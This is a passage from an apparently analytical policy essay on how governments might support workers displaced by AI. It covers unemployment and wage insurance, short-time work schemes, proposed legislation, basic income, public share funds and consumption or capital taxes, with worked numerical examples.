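Equitable Growth adds that longer benefits give people time to find a job that suits them, citing North Carolina, where job matches and wages worsened after the state cut benefits in 2013. European evidence is mixed. Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by about 0.5%. In Germany, Schmieder and colleagues (2016) found that longer benefits slightly lowered pay in the next job, because each extra month out of work reduced wages by about 0.8%. The effect on spending is a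 much stronger reason for longer benefits than the possibility of a better job.

The German research also supports making benefits longer in a slump. The effect of longer benefits on time out of work was no larger in recessions, when many more people used up their benefits. An AI transition might be different, because someone waiting for another clerical job in a shrinking occupation could lose months and still have to change occupation.

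CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports on a proposed federal rule that would require people claiming benefits to do more job searches each week. The rule might shorten some spells of unemployment where employers are hiring, but it wouldn't create more junior jobs.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people after they return to work. From 2002, Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over who lost a job to imports and took a lower-paid one. Under its most recent rules, the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year, and the formula was:

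yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly wage − new yearly wage)

Payments ended after two years or once they reached $10,000 in total. The Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022, when the programme's legal authority to do so ran out. For a worker whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000, the scheme would have worked like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
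| New wage | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Wage insurance | $6,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total | $42,000 | $40,000 | $36,000 |
| Share of old wage | 88% | 83% | 75% |

The second payment is smaller because total payments are limited to $10,000. A worker whose pay fell by $6,000 would have received $3,000 each year and stayed well below the limit.

Wage insurance starts when someone takes a job, which is when unemployment benefits stop, so it should encourage people to go back to work sooner. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested this by using Census Bureau records to compare workers who had lost jobs because of trade. Those a little over 50 could get wage insurance, while those a little under 50 couldn't. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference at that age was probably due to the insurance.

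In the first two years, eligible workers were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to have a job. The others later caught up, but eligible workers still earned more in total, mostly because they had gone back to work sooner. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that the scheme paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, even on cautious assumptions.

Suppose the worker above would otherwise draw $400 a week in benefits, and pays a quarter of the new wage in tax. Each week of earlier work then saves the government about $573 in benefits and added tax, so the full $10,000 pays for itself if the worker returns about 17 weeks sooner. But if the worker would have taken the same job at the same time anyway, the government saves nothing. For wage insurance to pay for itself, some workers must therefore return much sooner to offset the payments to those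 whose return date doesn't change.

A Canadian trial in the 1990s found a much weaker response. The Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. It raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points and did little to reduce spending on unemployment benefits. The American program may have had a larger effect partly because trade-displaced workers could otherwise spend a long time in training on extended benefits. The American result also applies to people near 50, many of whom had worked in factories. It would be risky to assume that wage insurance for office workers of all ages would cost nothing.

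Even if wage insurance did cost something, it would address one of the most lasting harms of displacement, lower pay in the next job. But by Davis and von Wachter's estimates, $10,000 replaces only a seventh of what a man who earned $50,000 loses after a mass layoff in good times. The old $50,000 limit would also exclude a developer who went from $120,000 to $80,000. And wage insurance can't help graduates looking for a first job, because they have no previous wage.

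*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes a federal version of wage insurance for workers over a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI. It doesn't give a formula for the payments. The plan would also create a national minimum for unemployment benefits and expand apprenticeships. It would be funded by taxing investment income more like wages, which Horwitz and Moller estimate could raise roughly $40 billion a year. That would cover four million people at $10,000 each if none of it went to the rest of the plan, so wage insurance looks affordable.

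### Paying people to work fewer hours

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer cuts all workers' hours instead of dismissing some workers, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, normally replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents.

Suppose a support firm loses a fifth of its calls in a recession. It has 100 agents who each earn $1,000 a week. If it cuts everyone's week from five days to four, each agent earns $800, and a subsidy of 60% of lost wages adds $120 (ignoring tax). The government pays $12,000 a week. If the firm had dismissed 20 agents instead, unemployment benefits at half pay would have cost $10,000 a week. For the extra $2,000 a week, all the agents keep their jobs, and when the calls return the firm still has trained agents to answer them.

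About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009, and unemployment hardly rose although output fell by more than 5%. The scheme was only part of the reason. Burda and Hunt (2011), in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*, point out that German firms had hired cautiously before the recession and could let workers use up banked overtime.

Evidence from Italy shows more clearly what short-time work does by itself. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2023) compared similar firms whose size and industry determined whether they qualified for a subsidy. At firms that used it, hours per worker fell by roughly 40%, and the number of employees was higher by a similar proportion than it would have been without the subsidy. But the jobs didn't last once the subsidy ended. Less productive firms were more likely to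 use the scheme, and when the downturn persisted, the subsidy kept workers from moving to firms that could have made better use of them.

The support firm would have the same problem if it lost a fifth of its work to AI. The calls would still come in, but each would permanently take less time. The government would have to keep paying $12,000 a week or let the firm dismiss 20 people who had not looked for another job during the subsidised months.

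A short, fixed period of support could still be useful. Since 30 agents usually leave each year, the firm could shrink to 80 in about eight months without dismissing anyone, and the agents could use their free day to train. But the firm would have to stop hiring beginners during that time.

Many American states already have small schemes of this kind. The bill that Wyden and other Democrats introduced in 2025 would have required every state to run one. It would have covered workers who lost up to 80% of their hours, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* reports that Congress has cancelled the unspent part of the grants it created for state schemes during the pandemic.

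### Help for anyone, or only for people displaced by AI

Governments could limit any of these payments to people who lose work because of AI. That would cost less and could allow more generous help for people whose occupation is disappearing. Voters may also be more willing to compensate people who lose from a change that makes everyone else richer, which was the argument for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

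If only workers displaced by AI qualify for help, it is hard to prove who they are. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 250 of them because of AI. Officials examine every case and get 80% right, so they approve 200 of the 250, but also 150 of the other 750. Of the 350 people who get help, 43% lost their jobs for some other reason, while 50 people displaced by AI get nothing. At $10,000 each, the programme costs $3.5 million plus the cost of the investigations, compared with $10 million for helping all 1,000. The restriction saves a lot of money, but partly by refusing people whose losses are just as large.

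An accuracy of 80% may be optimistic. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance had an easier question to answer, whether trade had caused a layoff, and they still applied very different standards. Until 2006, the Labor Department also refused help to programmers whose work had moved abroad, because it did not count software as an "article" under the law. With AI, even the employer may not know whether it caused a layoff, or may not want to admit it.

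A separate programme is also more likely to lapse. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that Congress would have to keep reauthorising one, and Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed when Congress didn't. The institute puts stronger unemployment insurance first, with wider eligibility and higher payments that last longer.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody knows which workers to single out. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion a decade ago that no one should train as a radiologist. Radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever, so a wage subsidy for radiologists would have been wasted. Unemployment insurance, by contrast, already exists in every state and pays whoever loses a job.

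This is persuasive for job losses that end in another job, but less so for permanent ones. One reader of The Argument replied that if machines could do every job, states would have to remove the time limit, then the job-search requirement, then the work-history rule, until unemployment insurance became a basic income. Equitable Growth also favours reform but thinks even a reformed system would fall short in a large structural change. These are reasons to prepare another policy for an extreme outcome, but identifying the people displaced by AI would still be just as hard.

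Cause-neutral support seems clearly better for basic income replacement. A government can measure how much a worker lost, but it often can't determine why. If money is short, it can give more to people with larger losses instead of favoring losses with a particular cause, as the wage insurance formula already does. A worker whose pay falls by $12,000 gets twice as much as one whose pay falls by $6,000, and nobody has to find out why either lost the old job. Horwitz and Moller would give up much of that simplicity by limiting their version to losses caused by AI.

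### The Wyden bill

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which he released with three other Democrats on 23 October 2026, combines the two approaches. Most of it would help unemployed people whatever the cause. The exception is Transition Wages, a new programme to support people displaced by AI while they retrain (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) cites reports of up to 26 additional weeks of payments, and of support for up to two years. Transition Wages would have the same problem as Trade Adjustment Assistance, because officials would need a way to decide who had lost a job to AI.

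The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. It would also set a minimum for the weekly payment:

weekly benefit = 75% of earnings in the worker's best recent quarter ÷ 13, up to the state's cap

The cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state with an average weekly wage of $1,200, the cap would be at least $800, so the developer who earned $2,000 a week would get at least 40% of the old wage instead of 20%. Someone who earned a steady $48,000 a year would get $692 a week. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

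Such generous benefits would give some people less reason to take a new job. The worker who used to earn $48,000 would get $692 a week in benefits, the same as a new job at $36,000 would pay. Taking that job would bring in no extra money until the benefits ran out. Wage insurance would add $115 a week to the new wage in the first year, so the two policies together would work better than higher benefits alone.

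The bill would create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system. The 2025 version set this at $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total, and covered the self-employed and people looking for a first job. If all 778,000 Americans who were looking for their first job in October had claimed it, it would have cost about $195 million a week, or $10 billion over a year if the number of claimants stayed the same. The real cost could be higher, because the allowance would give more people a reason to say they were looking. Still, the allowance would do more than any other part of the bill for the young people whom employers have stopped hiring.

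### Benefits that lengthen automatically

An automatic trigger increases support when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold, without a new vote. The United States has had one since 1970 in the Extended Benefits programme, which offers 13 to 20 more weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Its triggers work so badly that Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times, according to Equitable Growth. States also normally pay half the cost, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and have to find the money when their tax receipts are falling.

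The main trigger for extra weeks of unemployment benefits has a flaw that would matter a great deal in a lasting transition. It requires the share of the workforce on unemployment benefits to be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If the share rises from 3% to 6% and stays there, within two years it will no longer be higher than before, and the extra weeks will stop even though just as many people need them.

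The bill that Wyden introduced in 2025 would have removed that comparison, made the federal government pay the whole cost, and linked the number of extra weeks to the average unemployment rate over three months:

| State or national unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefits |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 |
| 6.5% | 26 |
| 7.5% | 39 |
| 8.5% | 52 |

The first 13 weeks would also have started if the national rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.

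The new bill builds on the 2025 bill, and news reports give the same top figure, 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the new bill as doubling benefits, which implies 52 weeks in total. In the 2025 bill, the 52 weeks came on top of the regular 26, for a total of 78, which would give someone who can't find work another half a year of income.

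These triggers suit a recession, when unemployment rises quickly. In an AI transition, their effect would depend on how much unemployment rose and how fast. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would trigger the longest benefits, but their substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6%, would not reach the first threshold. The half-point rule might still apply in that scenario, but only if most of the increase came within one year.

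If AI mainly reduced hiring, the triggers would probably not fire. If the number of people looking for a first job quadrupled from October's 778,000 and nothing else changed, unemployment would rise from November's 4.0% to about 5.3%, still below the first threshold. The half-point rule would apply if that number slightly more than doubled within a year, since half a percentage point of the American labour force of about 173 million is about 865,000 people. But graduates who took jobs in shops or stayed at university would not be counted as unemployed.

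Extra weeks of benefits are also the wrong response to a fall in hiring, because people who have never worked have no regular benefits to extend. They need the jobseeker's allowance, which should be available without a trigger.

A better trigger for extending displaced workers' benefits would be the share of claimants who use up their benefits without finding a job. State unemployment offices already have these records, and the share would rise if people from shrinking occupations were taking longer to find work, even with overall unemployment at 4%. For example, if a state's share normally stood at 35% and rose to 45%, the state could add 13 weeks of benefits. Each state would have to be compared with its own past, because far more people run out of benefits in states that offer 12 weeks than in states that offer 26. The measure would miss anyone who never claimed, so it should supplement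 the unemployment triggers rather than replace them.

Like the other bills before this Congress, Wyden's will lapse in January. In October, Blake thought it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Finance Committee. Democrats are about to take over the Senate, but the president could still veto the bill. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for waiting. The argument is particularly strong for unemployment insurance because most of the repairs would be worth making for the next ordinary recession, regardless of how AI affects jobs.

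## How to share income if wages fall for good

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining help people get from one job to the next, but they work only if the next job pays enough to live on. In Korinek and Suh's model, pay collapses once machines can do every task, so people would need an income that doesn't depend on wages. Current data don't show such a collapse. But public investment funds and new taxes take years to set up, so governments have to consider them before knowing whether they will need them.

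### Why temporary help would run out

Suppose a support agent who earned $48,000 a year can never again find work that pays more than $16,000. The old federal wage insurance paid half the difference, up to $10,000 in total. The agent would use that up in under eight months and then live on a third of the old wage. Congress could remove the limit, but this wouldn't help someone who starts work ten years later and has no old wage to insure. Longer unemployment benefits wouldn't help much either, since recipients must keep looking for jobs that no longer exist.

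The money for this help also comes largely from taxes on wages. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND study, found that individual income and payroll taxes provided 84% of federal revenue in 2024. The share from wages is somewhat lower because individual income taxes also cover investment income.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. AI raises total income by 20%, but labour's share falls from 60% to 30%:

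| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 120 |
| Wages | 60 | 36 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 84 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 10.8 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 12.6 |
| **Total tax** | **24** | **23.4** |

The government collects slightly less tax even though the economy is richer, and workers have lost 24. Replacing half of that loss would cost 12, or about half of all tax revenue.

ITIF (2026) objects that revenue would fall only if labour's share fell a long way, which it considers very unlikely because most displaced workers will find other jobs. The example supports the first point, since revenue falls only once labour's share drops below a third, but the need for support grows well before then.

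Raising the tax on wages would work only for a while. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax can raise:

highest wage-tax revenue, as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and less than 10% when it is 10%. Reaching even the 46% ceiling would take a 77% tax rate, so real governments would run short of money much sooner.

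AI could still improve the government's finances overall. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models a future in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster, 6% of workers are permanently displaced, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than the official projection by 49% of GDP. It would be lower by 94% of GDP if those owners paid tax at the average rate for the richest fifth of households. The shift of income to capital therefore costs the government almost half of the potential reduction in debt. Much of the improvement also depends on Congress letting benefits and public services grow more slowly than incomes.

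In the shorter run, the added tax revenue would be small compared with the possible need. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion. Shared equally among 250 million adults, that is $72 a month each. The $216 billion is a tenth of the deficit the Congressional Budget Office expects that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

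### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income would reach people whether or not they had ever worked, and nobody would have to decide whether AI had taken a recipient's job. Its main drawback is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would use 58% of that revenue.

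This gross cost exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay for their own payment through higher taxes. Korinek and Lockwood put personal income at roughly 80% of GDP, or about $24 trillion. A flat extra tax of 12.5% on that income would raise the $3 trillion:

| Yearly income | Payment | Extra tax | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
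| $96,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 | −$13,000 |

The real objection is therefore that the higher tax rate would give people less reason to earn. Paying for the scheme by cutting existing benefits would leave many poor families worse off. Hoynes and Rothstein, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found that a basic income gives a larger share of the money to childless, non-disabled people of working age than current programmes do.

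The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) estimates that the costs of displacement could absorb 15–40% of the new tax revenue from AI, and more than 100% with a universal benefit. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a very large rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that side effects could take back more than half of that, leaving less than 2.5% of GDP. The $1,000 payment costs about 10% of GDP. Growth alone won't pay for a basic income of this size, so the government would need new taxes.

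The best American evidence on how people respond to regular cash comes from a trial run by the research group OpenResearch with two non-profits, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and had low household incomes, averaging $29,900, so the larger payment raised a typical recipient's household income by 40%.

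According to the January 2026 revision of the study, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. Their labour market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients mainly used the time for leisure. They didn't find better jobs, though they had longer to look, and the study found no significant effect on education overall. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

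Those results are disappointing for anyone who hoped cash would help people build better careers. But for each dollar paid, household income from other sources fell by 28 cents, so the household was still 72 cents better off.

The trial is a limited guide to a permanent scheme. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a strong reason to stay in work, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it. A lifelong payment could reduce work more. However, the trial took place when employers wanted more workers. If there were permanently too few jobs, someone who chose to work less would leave more work for others, so the fall in hours would matter much less.

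### Public ownership

A government could also buy shares in companies and pay the returns to the public. Alaska has done something similar since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with its oil revenue. The dividend was $1,606 per person in 2019, or $134 a month. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but increased part-time work. That is encouraging, though the payment is far too small to live on.

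An investment fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $75 trillion to pay out $3 trillion a year. That is about the value Harvard GSAS gives for the entire American stock market. A fund that owned a tenth of the market could pay each adult about $100 a month, or $300 if AI tripled share prices.

The dividend would grow when capital gained most at workers' expense, so Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as a form of insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns ordinary returns and people still have their wages. But the insurance is worth most if the government buys shares early. Once investors expect huge profits from AI, share prices will already reflect them, and a late buyer will gain little.

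The government could borrow to buy the shares, but borrowing $7.5 trillion for a tenth of the market would add about 25% of GDP to the federal debt, and taxpayers would bear the loss if shares fell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that generative AI companies make a one-off tax payment in shares instead. That would avoid the debt, but officials would have to define an AI company, which gets harder as more companies use AI. A fund that held only publicly traded shares would also miss companies that stay private for years. Some AI companies might voluntarily share exceptional profits under a "windfall clause", but a government can't rely on such promises to fund a pension.

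Dynan and colleagues give two good reasons for the public to own shares through a fund, even though taxing profits at a higher rate could raise the same money. Companies that shift profits abroad to avoid tax do so to benefit their shareholders, who would include the public. Congress can also cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, while giving up a fund would probably meet more resistance. Keeping a fund doesn't guarantee its payouts, however. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have usually set the dividend from the state's fund below what the original formula would have paid and used the difference for other things.

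### Private ownership

Individual accounts would put the shares in people's own names. At a 4% payout, someone would need $300,000 to receive $12,000 a year. A worker who saved $2,000 a year and earned 5% after inflation would take about 44 years to reach that amount, so workers can't rely on saving from wages that may soon fall.

Few households start with much wealth. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) report in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* that in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the richest tenth of people hold 52% of household wealth and the poorest 40% hold about 3%. In the United States, the richest tenth hold nearly 80%. They propose accounts that people could draw on during long spells of unemployment, with subsidies for low earners, because forcing poor households to save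 would cut their spending. They intend the accounts for a moderate rise in unemployment, which the accounts suit better than a permanent fall in wages.

If wages fell permanently, the government would have to give people the shares, an idea called universal basic capital, and decide whether they could sell them. If sales were allowed, some people would sell early or invest badly, and ownership would gradually become concentrated again. Banning sales would make the accounts little different from a public fund that pays a dividend. A sensible compromise would let people spend the returns but not the shares.

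### Public jobs and shorter hours

If people need work as well as money, the government could employ them. In the 1930s, according to Dynan and colleagues, the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about three million Americans, when the labour force was about 50 million. Building projects now need more skill and machinery than they did then. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead, because some of that work takes little training or equipment, and many families who need care can't afford it.

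In the most severe scenario, about ten million people lose their place in the labour market. Employing them all in public jobs at $40,000 a year would cost $400 billion, plus the cost of managing them. That is less than a seventh of the gross cost of paying everyone $1,000 a month, because the money goes only to people who take a job. The saving disappears if wages fall so far that most workers want a public job. Some displaced people would also be unsuited to care work, and the people they looked after would suffer.

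Subsidising private employers would be simpler. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of a worker by roughly 15%. That could save jobs where a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, but not where a machine does an hour of a typist's work for $2.

A shorter working week would spread the remaining work among more people. A firm that needs 4,000 hours of work a week can employ 100 people for 40 hours or 125 people for 32. But the government has to choose whether workers or employers bear the cost. Existing workers bear it if their weekly pay falls by a fifth. Sanders and Takano propose keeping weekly pay the same, which would shift the cost to employers, who may then buy fewer hours. France made a small cut to the standard week in 1982, from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their monthly pay. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had worked 40 hours became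 more likely to lose their jobs than people who already worked slightly less.

Earlier retirement would free up jobs in a similar way, and Dynan and colleagues suggest lowering the ages for full pensions and public health insurance. Both policies create openings for displaced people only if they can do the work that others give up, and a former clerk couldn't replace a retiring surgeon, for example.

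### Ways to pay

Once wages have shrunk, Korinek and Lockwood prefer to raise money by taxing consumption. A 25% tax raises the price of a $100 purchase to $125, so a fifth of what people spend goes to tax. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. The tax therefore reaches people who live on investments, and it doesn't penalise them for saving, because they pay the same rate whenever they spend.

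Korinek and Lockwood roughly calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace every existing American tax. Americans consume about $20 trillion a year, so a consumption tax of about 15% on top of current taxes would raise $3 trillion. It would also raise prices, so the $1,000 payment would buy only what $870 buys now. The tax discourages paid work for as long as people still do it. It also encourages evasion and leads people to do for themselves what they would otherwise pay for, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Governments can limit these effects by enforcing the tax well and by setting higher rates for goods that go with activities they can't tax.

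A tax on income from capital would fall more directly on the people who gain most from AI, but it discourages saving and investment. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 40% of each year's return, it grows to only $243, which is 44% less. After one year, the loss is less than 2%. The tax therefore falls hardest on long-term investors, whose savings pay for new machinery. It can also drive investment abroad unless other countries tax capital income too. Korinek and Lockwood would use the tax mainly where evasion or other limits prevent a consumption tax from raising enough.

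People disagree about how heavily capital is already taxed. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that capital and labour both face top federal rates of about 40%. The rate for capital combines the 21% tax on profits with a tax of up to 23.8% on what shareholders receive. But shareholders can put off the second tax by not selling, and their heirs may never pay it on gains made before they inherited. Allowing for this, for tax breaks on new investment and for evasion, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income from AI would be taxed at only about 15%. Removing the exemption for heirs would close part of the gap without a new tax.

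Economic rents are a better target where governments can find them. A rent is a return beyond what the owner needed to make the investment worthwhile, such as the income from a well-placed piece of land or a monopoly's extra profit. In principle, a government can take most of it without changing anyone's behaviour. But rents are hard to tell from rewards for risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on AI, and one of them, which nobody can identify in advance, will earn $150 billion. The winner's $140 billion profit looks like a rent, but a 90% tax on it would leave the winner with only $24 billion. Each company would then get back $2.4 billion on average for its $10 billion, so none would invest.

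The government could avoid this by sharing the losses as well. If it paid 90% of every company's costs and took 90% of every company's receipts, each company would risk $1 billion to receive $1.5 billion on average, and investing would still make sense. But that would put a lot of public money at risk and give companies a strong incentive to inflate their costs. Land and radio spectrum are safer to tax first, because taxing them can't reduce the supply.

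To pay for AI's effects, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when they are sold to households. Governments could do this through an ordinary value-added tax, which lets businesses reclaim what they pay. Korinek and Lockwood classify a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital, which would discourage investment. A tax on all AI use would also raise costs for a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

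These taxes also have a small base for now. Cato Institute (2026) cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year, and notes that even a tax that took all of it wouldn't cover the federal deficit. A 10% tax would raise at most $140 billion, or $47 a month for each adult. The small base is a good reason not to rely on AI taxes for a basic income, but it isn't a reason to reject broader taxes on consumption or rents.

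If AI systems eventually owned most capital and reinvested nearly everything they earned, there would be little human spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI's capital to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital is about 4%, the assumed rate at which people discount the future. With other plausible values it is about 11%. This scenario is very speculative, and because the best rate depends so much on the assumed values, no one could say much today about what it should be.

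### Purpose and dependence on the state

Cash can't replace everything that people get from a job. Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp in which employment improved people's well-being more than cash alone did. Two-thirds of those with work would have continued for a while without pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in that future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment.

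Part of the harm of unemployment may come from breaking the social norm of working. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, even though they still had no job. If not working became normal at younger ages, it might hurt less. A government doesn't have to rely on this, since it can offer both a modest payment and optional public jobs.

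Dependence on the state is a harder problem. Workers can strike and taxpayers can complain, but people who live on a government payment have less to bargain with. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that political power will follow economic power, so only spreading capital itself will protect ordinary people. This is a good argument for giving people shares that the government can't easily take back. But if wealth becomes very concentrated, its owners could press for laws that weaken people's rights to those shares, so it would be safer to spread ownership before wealth becomes that concentrated.

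### Countries without AI firms

A country can lose wages to AI while the profits go to companies abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a Philippine call centre $100 for work that AI can do for $30. The AI company gets the $30, the bank saves $70, and the Philippines loses the jobs and the tax revenue from them. The Philippine government can't tax either company's gain, because neither earned it there.

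Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues add that small, open economies struggle to raise taxes on firms that can leave, and often pay more to borrow. In their simulation of AI unemployment under current benefits, a rise of ten percentage points would cost Belgium about 2.7% of GDP a year and the United States 0.4%, mainly because American benefits are much less generous. The simulation assumes that tax revenue rises in line with output, so it leaves out any loss of revenue from wage taxes. It would be most misleading for a country whose AI profits went abroad.

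A country can use a consumption tax to raise revenue from the AI services its residents buy, even when the seller is based abroad. It can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does. Neither option does much for a poor country that has no savings to invest and whose residents have lost the income they used to spend. Such a country would need a share of the tax revenue that richer countries collect, and no existing agreement provides nearly enough.

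### When to make support permanent

A falling labour share would not be enough to justify permanent payments, since total pay can rise while the share falls. Nor would high unemployment, since a recession can cause it.

The case for sharing income permanently would be strong if pay, tracked for the same workers and adjusted for inflation, fell for several years while output and investment grew quickly. It would also require that displaced workers fail to recover even where unemployment is low, and that good training courses no longer raise pay. Most importantly, pay would have to be falling in the jobs that displaced office workers move into, such as care and the skilled trades. If pay in those jobs were still rising, temporary help would remain the better choice, because displaced workers could move into them.

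Even if wages fell, nobody could be sure that the fall was permanent. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year. Waiting for certainty could leave people poor for a decade, while a large fixed payment could be hard to withdraw. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, therefore recommends starting with modest measures, such as small public purchases of shares, and expanding them if the need grows.

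A government could also tie the payment to capital's share of income. Suppose it promised to pay out a third of any rise in that share above 40%. In a $30 trillion economy, a rise to 55% would provide $1.5 trillion a year, or $500 a month for each adult. If labour's share recovered, the payment would shrink automatically.
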